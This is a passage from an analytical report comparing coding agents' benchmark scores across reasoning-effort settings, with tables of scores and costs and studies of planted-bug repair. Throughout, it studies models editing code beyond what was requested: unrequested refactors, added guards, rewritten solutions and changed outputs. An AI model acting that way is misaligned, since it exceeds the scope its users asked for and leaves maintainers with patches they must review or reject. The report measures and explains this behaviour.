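In the invented example, an instruction that brought violations at max effort back down to 5% would raise the score from 54% to about 63%, above the 57% at medium. If scope violations fully explained Opus 5's decline, then xhigh or max with the instruction should match or beat medium on the full set of tasks. Anthropic has published no such score.

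The results at medium effort contain a weaker hint. Main is part of Extended, so if all tasks count equally, the two scores imply that Opus 5 averaged 84% on the 50 easier tasks. The same calculation gives at least 86% for Opus 4.8 and 87% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Opus 5's lead over both models comes entirely from the harder tasks. A model that solves easy problems and then keeps editing would produce this pattern, but chance could also produce it, since the gaps are only two or three points over 250 runs per model.

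### Is it a limitation of the model?

Anthropic concludes from its experiment that the decline is "not primarily a model limitation". It also points out that the grader penalises out-of-scope changes "even if they are high-quality or helpful". Both statements are fair if the question is what Opus 5 can do, since the model can evidently write a small patch at high effort when asked.

But FrontierCode tests what an agent does without that reminder. Lu and colleagues deliberately keep the task descriptions short, about a third of the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro, and expect the agent to infer what the maintainer wants from the same context a human contributor would have. Most experienced contributors know that a maintainer who asks for a bug fix doesn't want a refactor in the same patch. By that standard, needing a reminder is a weakness, even if it is easy to fix. It also matters in practice,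 because many developers won't add the reminder until they have had to review a bloated patch.

Even if the extra changes were helpful, they could still lower the score, because FrontierCode's criteria measure only whether the maintainer would accept the patch as submitted, and a maintainer can reasonably reject good code.

### Other explanations for the decline

The simplest alternative explanation is chance. Each score on Main averages 500 runs, five on each of 100 tasks. Even if every run were as unpredictable as a coin toss, chance would typically move the average by about 2.2 percentage points and the gap between two effort levels by about 3.2. The real figures should be smaller, because a model passes some tasks every time and fails others every time. Chance could therefore easily explain a gap of a point or so between medium and high, which Anthropic's explanation doesn't cover because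 it applies only to the decline above high. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a large drop at both xhigh and max. The similar result on Extended is weaker evidence against chance than it seems, because two thirds of its tasks are the Main tasks.

Opus 5 could also have failed other criteria more often at higher effort. For example, it may have broken the rule on internet use. A model that works harder may search the web more, and if it finds the project's own fix, the run can score zero even if the patch is tidy. Opus 5 may also have run out of time. Anthropic says that the agents receive no information about timeouts, so if a run has a limit, a model at max effort could reach it before finishing the work.

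A count of scope failures alone could understate the effect of over-editing, because the grader would record some harmful unrequested edits as other kinds of failure. If Opus 5 fixed the bug but also refactored a neighbouring function and broke it, the grader would record a regression. An unneeded guard that rejected valid input would show up as a correctness failure.

Grading may also be less reliable for larger patches. On open-ended tasks, a language model adapts the hidden tests to the function names and error messages the agent chose. When a patch reorganises the surrounding code, the model has more to adapt and so more chances to make a mistake. Over-editing would still have caused the zero in such a case, but the zero would be a grading error, and a maintainer might have accepted the patch.

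Results broken down by effort level and criterion would settle most of this. Cognition or Anthropic could report, for each level, the share of patches that pass every correctness check and the share of those that then fail on scope. They could also recalculate the score without the scope criteria. If the recalculated score kept rising from medium to max, scope would explain the decline. If it fell as much as the official score, Lee's explanation would be wrong or badly incomplete. Pass rates by effort level would also help, because if the pass rate held steady at xhigh while the score fell, the lost points would have to come from non-blocking criteria such as readability.

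### Which effort level is best for other models?

If higher effort usually caused enough over-editing to outweigh its benefits, most models would score best on FrontierCode below their top effort setting. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, a page that tracks results on the benchmark, lists the effort level at which each of 15 models with named levels scored best. Opus 5's entry comes from the system card, and the rest come from the data file behind Cognition's leaderboard as of 5 October 2026.

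| Model | Harness | Best effort level | Score on Main, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | medium | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not listed | medium | 53.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | max | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | xhigh | 52.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | medium | 50.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | medium | 50.2% |
| SWE-2 | Devin | max | 50.0% |
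| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | max | 49.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | high | 48.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | Grok Build | high | 47.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Codex | max | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Chisel | medium | 41.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Chisel | max | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Chisel | medium | 34.4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Chisel | max | 31.8% |

Six of the 15 models scored highest at medium effort and six at max, so Opus 5's pattern is common but not universal. The split doesn't follow overall ability, since two of the top three models peaked at medium and the third at max.

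The best effort setting also varies among models from the same vendor. Opus 5.5 did best at medium, while Sonnet 5.5, from the same company and generation, did best at xhigh. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did best at max and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, at medium, though their best scores were less than a point apart. A team that kept using max after upgrading from GPT-6 Sol would have paid for extra work with no gain on this benchmark.

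These pairs also suggest that the harness alone is unlikely to explain the result. Both Claude 5.5 models ran in Claude Code, and both versions of Sol ran in Codex, OpenAI's harness. If the harness alone determined the best effort level, the models in each pair should have peaked at the same level. A harness could still affect a particular model's result, for instance if its standing instructions encourage thoroughness and the model follows them more closely at higher effort.

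However, scoring highest at medium effort is only weak evidence that a model over-edits. Its score might fall steeply above medium, as it would if the model kept breaking scope limits, or it might stay flat, with medium ahead by chance. The table doesn't show which happened, and picking the highest of several noisy scores makes the best level look more meaningful than it is. A model that scores highest at max effort, such as GPT-6 Astra, could still be over-editing if its correct fixes increased faster than its scope violations. Only Opus 5 has a published explanation for its result and a test of that explanation.

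### Would the pattern hold on version 2.0?

Cognition compares FrontierCode versions 1.1 and 2.0 using each model's score at its best effort level, but doesn't say which level that is. The comparison doesn't include Opus 5. Opus 5.5 leads on both versions, and it scored highest at medium effort on 1.1, but the comparison doesn't show whether medium is still its best level on 2.0.

There are reasons to expect the peak to move up on version 2.0. Its reference solutions change nearly twice as many lines, so the size limits presumably allow more, and a 34-line refactor would stand out less. The new thoroughness criteria also reward an agent for finding problems that the prompt doesn't mention, which Opus 5 seems to be good at. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the model found the root cause of a real bug in a popular package manager and fixed an edge case that the community's patch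 had missed. Looking beyond the request might lower Opus 5's score on version 1.1 but raise it on version 2.0.

On the other hand, larger codebases have more code to tidy up, and the added blockers make it more likely that a single mistake will lose the whole score. Some of these blockers cover design, so an overambitious refactor could fail them. Without scores by effort level, we can't tell which effect is larger.

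### Cognition's position

Besides selling Devin, Cognition trains models that appear on its own leaderboard. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertises that SWE-2 scored 50.0% on version 1.1 Main, within one point of Fable 5.1, at a 64% lower cost. Cognition trained SWE-2 at all effort levels in a single run, and the model did best at max effort, running in Cognition's own harness. Because Cognition writes the grading criteria, it knows better than its competitors what to train for, even if it never trains on the tasks.

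There is little sign that Cognition has tilted the results in its own favour. It published SWE-2's fall from 50.0% to 23.9% on version 2.0, a much larger drop than Opus 5.5's, and maintainers from outside the company wrote the criteria. For the Opus 5 result, Cognition's more relevant interest is in the benchmark's reputation. A score that falls at higher effort could look like a defect in the test, but Lee's explanation makes it evidence that the test works. The explanation also suits Anthropic because it attributes the lower scores to taste and prompting. These interests don't make the explanation false, but the two organisations best placed to check it both have reasons to be satisfied with it.

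Outsiders can't easily check this. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, so independent researchers can't rerun Opus 5 at each effort level and read the patches. Cognition does offer the evaluation to companies that make models, and Anthropic evidently had enough access to try the tasks with an extra instruction. Anthropic could probably also count how many of Opus 5's patches failed on scope at each effort level.

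## Does more effort raise scores on other coding benchmarks?

More effort usually raises scores, including Claude Opus 5's, on benchmarks that mainly grade whether the code works. The gains tend to get smaller and cost more at the higher effort settings. Opus 5 scored slightly lower at max than at xhigh on two benchmarks, but over-editing probably isn't the reason, and the only drop with published figures is small enough that it could be due to chance.

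### DeepSWE

DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in 91 open-source repositories. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch, so that models can't have seen the solutions in training. In one, the agent has to add configuration-file support to Cliffy, a TypeScript library for command-line programs. The prompts are about half as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, but the solutions need 5.5 times as much code. According to Epoch AI, each task has a hand-written checker that tests what the program does, however the agent implemented it. Each configuration on the public leaderboard gets four runs.

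In Anthropic's own test on DeepSWE, which doesn't grade scope, Opus 5 averaged 57.7% at low effort and 68.8% at max over five trials, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*. The 11-point gain is larger than the margins of error on the public leaderboard, which ranged from ±1 to ±6 points in June (DeepSWE, 2026).

The model that did best at medium effort on FrontierCode did better at max than at low effort on DeepSWE. We would expect this if higher effort made its fixes correct more often but also made its patches larger. The result doesn't prove the over-editing explanation, though, because DeepSWE tasks require a lot of new code, while FrontierCode 1.1 tasks often need only a few lines.

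Results for other models are more mixed. The June leaderboard shows each model at its best setting, which was max for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and xhigh for GPT-5.5, all above the models' defaults. Among newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best at high on DeepSWE and at medium on FrontierCode, so it resembles Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra's best published results were at xhigh on DeepSWE and at max on FrontierCode. Either Datacurve hadn't run Astra at max, or Astra is a counterexample to the idea that models always do best at a higher effort setting when a benchmark doesn't grade scope.

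The top settings are expensive. Fable 5 at max cost $21.63 per task and scored 70%, while GPT-5.5 at xhigh cost $7.23 and scored 67%. The margins of error were 4 and 6 points, respectively, so the extra $14 per task may not have bought a better result.

### CursorBench

The most complete recent curves come from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. Its benchmark, CursorBench, uses tasks from real sessions in the editor. The tasks are often ambiguous and involve several files, and they include finding bugs, refactoring and planning as well as writing code. Epoch AI describes the result as a correctness score.

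Version 4.1 lists 12 models at between three and six effort levels each. Moving up one level raised the score in all 41 possible comparisons. These are the scores for six of the models, with the average cost per task in brackets:

| Model | low | medium | high | xhigh | max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 53.4% ($4.26) | 54.2% ($5.01) | 56.5% ($10.51) | 58.8% ($17.84) | 61.3% ($48.11) |
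| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.7% ($1.43) | 50.0% ($2.85) | 54.5% ($3.87) | 56.7% ($6.54) | 58.1% ($11.88) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31.8% ($0.44) | 34.3% ($0.63) | 43.8% ($1.41) | 49.9% ($3.13) | 54.4% ($8.63) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.8% ($0.08) | 34.2% ($0.17) | 37.5% ($0.31) | 45.2% ($0.56) | 48.4% ($1.14) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.0% ($0.98) | 28.7% ($1.97) | 33.2% ($3.00) | 37.4% ($4.32) | 40.9% ($7.60) |
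| Gemini 4 Neon | 45.5% ($1.26) | 57.7% ($3.07) | 63.7% ($6.54) | 65.4% ($10.67) | not listed |

Cursor doesn't state how many times it ran each task, and it warns that small score differences may not be meaningful. A single gap of a point or two could therefore be due to chance, but chance could not explain 41 increases and no decreases.

Opus 5.5 did best at medium on FrontierCode 1.1, but on CursorBench it gained another eight points between medium and max. CursorBench may penalize some unrequested edits, since it includes problems on following instructions and keeping to a design. Any such penalties were too small to cancel the gains from more effort. Opus 5 isn't on the CursorBench 4.1 list, but Cursor's *Spend less and ship more with your models* reports that it scored 69.3% at xhigh and 70.0% at max on version 3.2, for $7.35 and $8.23 per task.

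For Opus 5.5 on version 4.1, going from low to medium effort cost about 19 cents per task for each percentage point gained, while going from xhigh to max cost about $3.80 per point. For Fable 5.2, going from xhigh to max cost about $12 per point. Its max setting cost 11 times as much as low and scored eight points higher.

Changing the model is an alternative to raising effort, and neither is always cheaper. Sonnet 5.5 at max effort and Opus 5.5 at high effort got nearly the same score, but Sonnet cost more than twice as much. Haiku 5.5 at max effort, however, beat Opus 5.5 at low effort by almost six points and cost less.

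A lower setting doesn't always save money either. Gemini 4 Argon cost $7.96 per task at low and $7.64 at medium. At low it used less than a third as many tokens, by Cursor's count, but took 121 steps instead of 101. The harness resends the conversation at every step, so if too little thinking leads to more steps, the added cost can cancel out the savings.

### Opus 5's drop at max effort

Frontier-Bench v0.1 has 74 command-line tasks in areas such as computational biology, computer-aided design and formal proof. It now appears to be published as Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has the same number of tasks and identical scores for three models. Anthropic ran Opus 5 five times on each task, and it scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high, 44.4% at xhigh and 43% at max. Compared with xhigh, the model used 64% fewer output tokens at low and 19% fewer at high.

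The drop from xhigh to max is 1.4 points, or about five successes out of 370 attempts. Anthropic calls it "within noise", and by a rough calculation, chance alone could easily produce a difference of two or three points with this many attempts. The 14-point rise from low to high is far too large to dismiss as noise.

Lee's over-editing explanation for FrontierCode fits Frontier-Bench badly. Many of Frontier-Bench's tasks require something other than a patch, such as a CAD file, a formal proof or a musical score, so there may be no surrounding code to refactor. Even when there is, an unrequested edit can lower the score only by breaking something the checker tests or by using up time the agent needed for the task.

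If the drop is real, another possible cause is Anthropic's safety filters. They refused 5% of Opus 5's calls, affecting 4% of attempts, and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over when they did. Longer runs make more calls, so they have more chances to trigger the filters. Anthropic doesn't break these refusals down by effort level.

The other drop is on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, which averages several benchmarks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 67 at xhigh in Claude Code, level with GPT-5.6 Sol at max in Codex. The Decoder describes Opus 5's score at max as slightly worse, but the only published evidence is the chart it reproduces. Without an exact score at max or the number of runs, readers can't tell whether the drop is larger than chance would produce.

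*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that in spring 2026 the index combined hard tasks from SWE-bench Pro, an older version of Terminal-Bench, and SWE-Atlas-QnA, a set of questions about codebases. Agents submit no patch when they answer a question, so over-editing couldn't lower that part of the score. The mix may have changed by July, because Opus 5 took first place that month with the same 67 points Opus 4.7 had scored in the spring. Scores for each component at xhigh and max would show where Opus 5's performance fell.

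Opus 4.7 scored 67 points at max effort and below 63 at every lower setting. So the index, at least in its spring version, does not generally give models lower scores at their highest setting.

### Ninety attempts at one application

In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had agents build one application 90 times, whereas most benchmarks give an agent many tasks and run each a few times. The application was a shared online board where a team posts notes while reviewing its past work. Every run started from the same detailed specification, which required live updates between users, data that survives a restart, and a Docker container, which packages a program with what it needs to run.

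An evaluator scored 14 features of each finished application. A feature got three points if it worked the first time, two if it worked after one corrective prompt, and one if it never worked. The maximum score was 42. The corrective prompts described only the symptom, so the model had to find the cause.

The effort comparison used Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, with six runs for each combination of effort level and condition. Some runs had Playwright, a tool that lets the agent operate the application in a browser. Others had a prompt, either long or one paragraph, that asked for a polished visual design.

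| Condition | Perfect first time at high | Perfect first time at xhigh | Median cost, high to xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $3.06 to $3.33 |
| Playwright | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | $4.34 to $5.59 |
| Long design prompt | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | $4.28 to $5.17 |
| Short design prompt | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | $4.14 to $4.73 |

Mehta's main comparison covers the first three rows. At high effort, 5 of 18 applications were perfect at the first attempt, compared with 16 of 18 at xhigh. The high-effort runs needed 16 corrective prompts in total, and the xhigh runs needed three. The average score barely reflects this difference. It rose only from 41.0 to 41.8, because a feature that fails and is then repaired keeps two of its three points.

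Mehta ran the short design prompt several weeks later and left it out of the main comparison. Including it lowers the xhigh figure to 17 of 24, compared with 6 of 24 at high, so the difference is still large.

With no additions, the median run added about 2,200 lines of code at high and 2,150 at xhigh. In the other three conditions, xhigh runs added 11% to 36% more code than high runs. These line counts don't measure over-editing, because the agents built applications from scratch and had no existing code to leave alone.

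The difference between 5 and 16 out of 18 is much too large to be luck, but it could have causes other than effort. Mehta didn't assign the conditions at random, so the study is observational. Most of the faults at high effort involved installing packages or building the Docker container, and both can depend on which versions of third-party software are available that day. If the high and xhigh runs took place on different days, a change in one package could account for some of the gap.

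The amount of work the agents did adds to this doubt. With no additions, high and xhigh runs produced nearly the same number of output tokens (46,000 and 45,000), took nearly the same model time (9.1 and 9.2 minutes) and reread the same amount of stored context. Without a measurable increase in work, it is harder to explain how the higher setting stopped four out of six applications from failing, though perhaps the model used its tokens more carefully at xhigh.

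One person did all the functional grading, and Mehta doesn't describe hiding the effort level from that person. The study also compares only two neighbouring levels of one model on one application, so it can't show what happens at max effort or when an agent repairs an existing project. It is most useful as a warning against relying on one run per setting, since identical instructions at high effort produced anything from a perfect application to one that scored 39.

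### How extra work can help

Agents take many more steps at higher effort. On CursorBench, Opus 5.5 averaged 32 steps per task at low and 144 at max, and Fable 5.2 went from 34 to 295. Cursor doesn't break these steps down into reading files, running tests and making edits. Hallie's description of Claude suggests that many are reads and checks, which can reveal mistakes before the agent hands over its work.

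The pattern is similar for office work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5 averaged 76 turns at high effort, 91 at xhigh and 103 at max on a benchmark of professional tasks. The time per task rose from 25.7 to 36.2 minutes.

Mehta's results suggest that the extra care helps agents catch faults that keep a program from running. At xhigh, the Docker container worked the first time in 17 of 18 runs, compared with 13 of 18 at high. The development version of the application, which runs without Docker, started the first time in all 18. An agent can often find these faults by installing the packages and starting the program, but this step is easy to skip when the code already looks finished.

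Adding Playwright raised the median cost by 42% at high effort and 68% at xhigh, but functional scores stayed about the same. The extra money went mainly on rereading a conversation full of screenshots and tool output. Playwright shows the agent a rendered page, which doesn't help when the container won't build. A test that built and started the container might have helped more, but Mehta didn't try one.

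More work on the same code can help a lot when the agent has a reliable way to check itself. In the ProgramBench benchmark, the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. It can run the original and compare the output. Anthropic let Opus 5 continue from its earlier code four times, with a fresh context each time, and the share of hidden tests that passed rose from 83% to 93%. This tested repeated attempts, not a higher effort setting, but it shows that extra work doesn't have to damage code that already works.

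Higher effort already made a large difference to some older models. On SWE-rebench, a benchmark of real repository tasks, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B nearly doubled its resolve rate in high-effort mode.

### How extra work can hurt

The clearest danger of more effort is running out of time. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Opus 4.8 took an average of 8.8 minutes per task at medium effort and 17.7 at max on the Artificial Analysis index. If a benchmark stops every run after 15 minutes, an agent that would have solved the problem in 20 gets no credit. DeepSWE counts a timeout as a failure, so a score curve that flattens at max could reflect the time limit as much as the model's ability.

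Benchmark makers have started to correct for this. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task an eight-hour limit, set after running the tasks with ample time and computing power to find a limit that didn't affect the results. The strongest models now rarely or never time out, and the scores are less noisy than in version 3.0. CursorBench 4.1 also has a longer time limit than CursorBench 4.0, which may partly explain why its curves keep rising up to max effort.

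A long run can also fill a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, and DeepSWE counts this as a failure too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes hit the limit on how much it could write. A higher output limit might have helped, but Terminal-Bench hadn't switched it on. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, which reports results on the same 66 tasks, notes that runs at higher effort settings, such as Sonnet 5's, cost far more without a proportional gain.

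Some of the extra time goes to checks that are much larger than necessary. In a separate set of very long tasks, Terminal-Bench reports agents running a project's full test suite, which can take more than 20 minutes, when a few tests of the latest change would have been enough. An agent that checks its work more often at higher effort would lose this time more often.

Overthinking is a different problem, in which the extra reasoning itself leads to a worse answer. The model might abandon a correct fix, or build something complicated to handle a case that never occurs. Anthropic treats overthinking as a real risk in its advice to developers. Benchmark scores are poor evidence for it, however, because a timeout, a full context and a bad decision all appear as the same failed task. None of the 12 models on CursorBench 4.1 did worse at a higher effort level, so if overthinking made them fail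 some tasks, the extra effort helped them solve at least as many others. That may not hold for easier work, where there are fewer failures for extra effort to fix.

An agent could also fix the bug, keep editing and break the fix. This is the most plausible way for over-editing to lower a score on a benchmark that doesn't grade scope. It is hard to detect because only the final code is graded, and a fix that the agent broke gets the same result as one that never worked. Testing copies of the code saved during the run would show whether the agent ever had a working fix. Anthropic graded such copies on ProgramBench to compare single agents with teams, but it published only averages over all the tasks, where gains on some programs can offset losses on others.

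In one run of Mehta's study with the short design prompt, the agent added an optional blur effect to give the page visual depth. This broke a required feature, dragging notes between columns, and blurred the comment panel. Dragging failed the first time in 11 of 40 Claude Code runs with a design prompt and 5 of 45 without one. The prompt had asked for visual polish, so the blur wasn't an unrequested edit, and effort wasn't the cause. But raising effort to xhigh didn't remove the risk, since the only two imperfect runs in the main xhigh comparison failed on dragging.

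### When the extra cost buys something

Extra effort raises scores very little on tasks that models already solve. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Opus 5 at 97.0% for $1.29 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% for $0.10. The difference is three of the 500 tasks. Scores this high leave almost no room for improvement at any effort setting.

Extra effort helps more on hard tasks that involve several files or an unclear cause. The CursorBench curves suggest that most models should run at least at medium on such work, and that the step to high is often good value too. Above high, the choice depends on how serious a failure would be. Paying $5.34 more per task to run Opus 5.5 at max instead of xhigh makes sense for a fault that is holding up a release, but not for a routine change that a developer will review anyway.

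A better model at a lower effort setting may cost less than a weaker model at a higher one. In Snorkel AI's (2026) results for Senior SWE-Bench, another coding benchmark, Opus 5 at high effort solved 40% more of the tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, at max effort. Opus 5's output cost $1.80, compared with $3.43 for Opus 4.8.

For a new application, the comparison should include the developer's time. In Mehta's runs with no additions, xhigh cost 27 cents more than high and needed an average of 0.67 fewer corrective prompts. If effort caused the improvement, avoiding each prompt cost about 40 cents, less than most developers earn in a minute.

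An agent that can run the relevant checks has more to gain from extra effort, because it can use the time to find out whether it is right. The gain at xhigh was about as large without Playwright as with it, but all of Mehta's agents could run commands, so the comparison doesn't cover agents that can only read and write files. At higher effort, such an agent can read more code and reason for longer, but it can't discover that a package won't install. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench also let agents run their code, so the gains on those benchmarks are probably larger than an agent without that access would get from the same setting.

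A passing test signals that the agent can stop, but it doesn't discourage edits to the surrounding code. For a one-line fix in a project with good tests, low or medium effort may be enough to find the answer, so any extra work at xhigh would go into something other than finding the fix.

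## How much do models change when the smallest fix is known?

Knowing how small a fix can be helps show how far a patch goes beyond it. With a real bug, even the developer's own patch may be too large or too small. Several research groups avoid this problem by breaking working code themselves, because knowing what they broke gives them a small edit that repairs it.

These experiments show that many models rewrite much more than necessary, even when the fix is a single character. They also come closest to a controlled test of whether more effort makes models over-edit. More reasoning led to larger edits in some models and smaller edits in others.

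### Planting a bug

The experimenter takes a short program that passes its tests and makes a small change, such as turning `<=` into `<`. If the tests still pass, the experimenter discards the change. Otherwise, a model has to repair the broken program, given a description of what the program should do. The tests show whether the repair works, and the original program shows how little the model could have changed.

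In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two bugs into the solution to each of 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, an existing set of programming tasks with solutions and tests. They used 14 kinds of bug, including off-by-one errors, flipped conditions and swapped functions such as `max` for `min`. The functions average about ten lines. Half of the fixes replace a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

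Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, used language models to write the bugs, because bugs made by simple mechanical changes had been too easy for leading models in a pilot. Their main set has 5,751 programs, each with one to four single-line bugs. A smaller set of 484 programs has bugs that span several lines, and 228 of those programs are in files from real repositories.

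### Measuring the excess

Zhu and colleagues compare three versions of each function: the broken code C, the original working code G, and the model's repair M. The distance d(X, Y) is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn X into Y, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count. The excess edit distance is then:

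excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

A score of zero means the model changed as much as the true fix does.

Suppose a function has 89 tokens and ends with `return day <= last_day`. The experimenter changes `<=` to `<`, so the function rejects the last day of every month. The true fix replaces one token, so d(G, C) is 1/89, or about 0.01. A model makes this fix but also inserts `if not isinstance(day, int): return False`, a guard against input that isn't a whole number. The guard adds 11 tokens, so the model changes 12 in total and its version is 100 tokens long. That makes d(M, C) 12/100, or 0.12, and the excess about 0.11.

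The second measure is added cognitive complexity, which is M's cognitive complexity score minus G's. The score rises with the branches, loops and nesting in a piece of code. The guard contains one `if`, so it adds 1.

Chai and colleagues count lines and bugs instead:

- precision = lines needed for the bugs that the model fixed ÷ all lines that the model edited
- recall = bugs that the model fixed ÷ bugs planted

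If the guard takes two lines, the model edited three lines but needed only one, so its precision is 33% and its recall is 100%. If the program had contained a second bug that the model missed, recall would fall to 50%. To decide whether a model fixed a bug, the researchers combine its edit for that bug with the true fixes for all the others and run the tests. They also give credit for a fix that is one or two lines longer than the true one, if it needs the extra lines.

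*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines correctness and edit size in one score. A repair counts only if it passes the tests and makes at most *p* times as many line edits as the true fix. The repair with the guard makes three times as many line edits as necessary, so it counts at *p* = 3 but not at *p* = 2.

Edit distance agrees fairly well with reviewers' judgments. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs, and in 95% of the decided cases most of them found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) also found in *PAFT* that an edit-distance measure was the best automatic predictor of how reviewers would judge a patch.

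### How much models over-edit

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 model settings, counting a model twice if they ran it both with and without reasoning. The average excess was 0.195, which in a 100-token function is like fixing the bug and adding about 25 unnecessary tokens. The lowest was 0.060, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, and the highest was 0.438, for GPT-5 at high effort.

Over-editing varies widely between repairs. In a larger run, five models produced 8,195 working repairs. About a third had no excess, and half had an excess of 0.1 or less, while 6% had at least 0.5. In one extreme case, where changing a single line was enough, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The one-line fix and GPT-5.4's repair passed the same five tests.

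Among the 530 repairs with the largest excess, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task again instead of repairing the existing solution, and 35% changed the program's outputs or side effects in ways the tests didn't catch. For example, GPT-5.5 repaired a program that saves one record per line but made it save a single list instead, which would break any other program that reads the file line by line. These percentages are approximate because GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, and five models that relabelled a sample agreed only moderately on which repairs had changed the program's outputs or side effects.

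Models can fix programs correctly without making large edits. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 92% of the programs with an average excess of 0.07, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning repaired 82% with an excess of 0.30.

Chai and colleagues told every model to make minimal edits, yet none exceeded 72% precision on the main set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex both passed the tests about 76% of the time, but Sonnet's precision was 72% and Codex's was 40%. These figures make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the researchers removed 1,838 programs that most models repaired perfectly. With those programs included, precision was 78% for Sonnet and 50% for Codex.

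The set with longer bugs gave a similar result for newer models. GPT-5.5 passed the tests more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (84% against 76%) but had lower precision (61% against 78%). So two studies with different bugs and measures found that GPT models of this period made larger edits than Claude models. METR's maintainers found a similar gap in code quality.

Chai and colleagues also found evidence that over-editing can make a model fail tests. They inspected failed repairs that contained some correct edits, and in 39% of them the model had fixed every planted bug but broken something else.

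The blog post *Coding Models Are Doing Too Much* also reports results on 400 corrupted Python problems, but it shouldn't count as a third study because it is almost certainly an earlier account of Zhu and colleagues' project. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on Hacker News, traced the post's prompts to a GitHub account that also hosts the code for their paper. In *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*, the April 2026 discussion of the post, he wrote that over-editing hadn't shown up in Claude Code or Codex for quite a while. This is one user's impression, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the study, which sent requests directly to the models. Claude Code and Codex add their own instructions, which may discourage large edits.

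### Does more reasoning lead to larger edits?

Zhu and colleagues report results for 19 models both with and without reasoning. "With reasoning" meant the highest available effort for most models and a thinking budget of 10,000 tokens for Claude. Only GPT-5 has results at two named effort levels, minimal and high. No model has results at three or more levels, so the study can't show at what effort level over-editing begins.

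The table shows the average excess for eight of these models. The last column covers requests that also included an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible.

| Model | Plain request, without → with reasoning | Request to keep the original code, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal → high) | 0.397 → 0.438 | 0.270 → 0.228 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 → 0.395 | 0.285 → 0.226 |
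| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 → 0.299 | 0.157 → 0.159 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.210 → 0.218 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.129 → 0.145 | 0.082 → 0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.101 → 0.094 | 0.066 → 0.059 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.079 → 0.060 | 0.049 → 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 → 0.075 | 0.056 → 0.059 |

With the plain request, reasoning was associated with larger edits in eight of the 19 models and smaller edits in 11, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Zhu and colleagues also compared some of the pairs using only the tasks that both versions solved, and the effect still depended on the model. Differences between models were much larger than the effect of reasoning. GPT-5.5 had about four times the excess of Opus 4.7, with or without reasoning.

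GPT-5 is the most relevant case because the comparison varies its effort setting. With the plain request, high effort produced larger edits than minimal effort, more added complexity (3.8 vs. 2.9) and slightly fewer working repairs (71.3% vs. 73.8%). When GPT-5 was asked to keep the original code, high effort produced smaller edits than minimal effort and slightly more working repairs (78.5% vs. 76.5%). This resembles the effect of Anthropic's scope instruction on Opus 5.

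The resemblance may be a coincidence. The differences in working repairs are ten and eight tasks out of 400, with one attempt at each, so chance could explain them. Of the eight models whose edits grew with reasoning, five showed the same reversal in edit size when asked to keep the original code. But four of the other 11 models, including DeepSeek V3.2, reversed in the opposite direction.

Chai and colleagues' results give more support to the idea that reasoning makes edits larger, though they include only two pairs of models. Precision was 45.0% for the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 and 48.4% for the ordinary version, and 51.7% and 56.6% for the same versions of Kimi K2. Both gaps are larger than the margins of error, which were about one point per score. The thinking versions also passed the tests more often, by eight and nine points.

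These pairs differ in more than how long the model thinks. The thinking versions could write up to 32,000 tokens and the others only 8,000. The two Kimi models also had different training, which can change the size of edits. Ke and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to repair programs and rewarded it only for correct repairs. On Python, its share of correct repairs rose from 86% to 90%, but the share that were correct and no larger than the true fix fell from 61% to 47%. On Verilog, a language for designing circuits, correct repairs rose from 57% to 68% and those that were also minimal fell from 37% to 8%. If a company trained its reasoning model in a similar way, the model might over-edit even when it thinks briefly. Comparing one model at different effort levels keeps the training the same.

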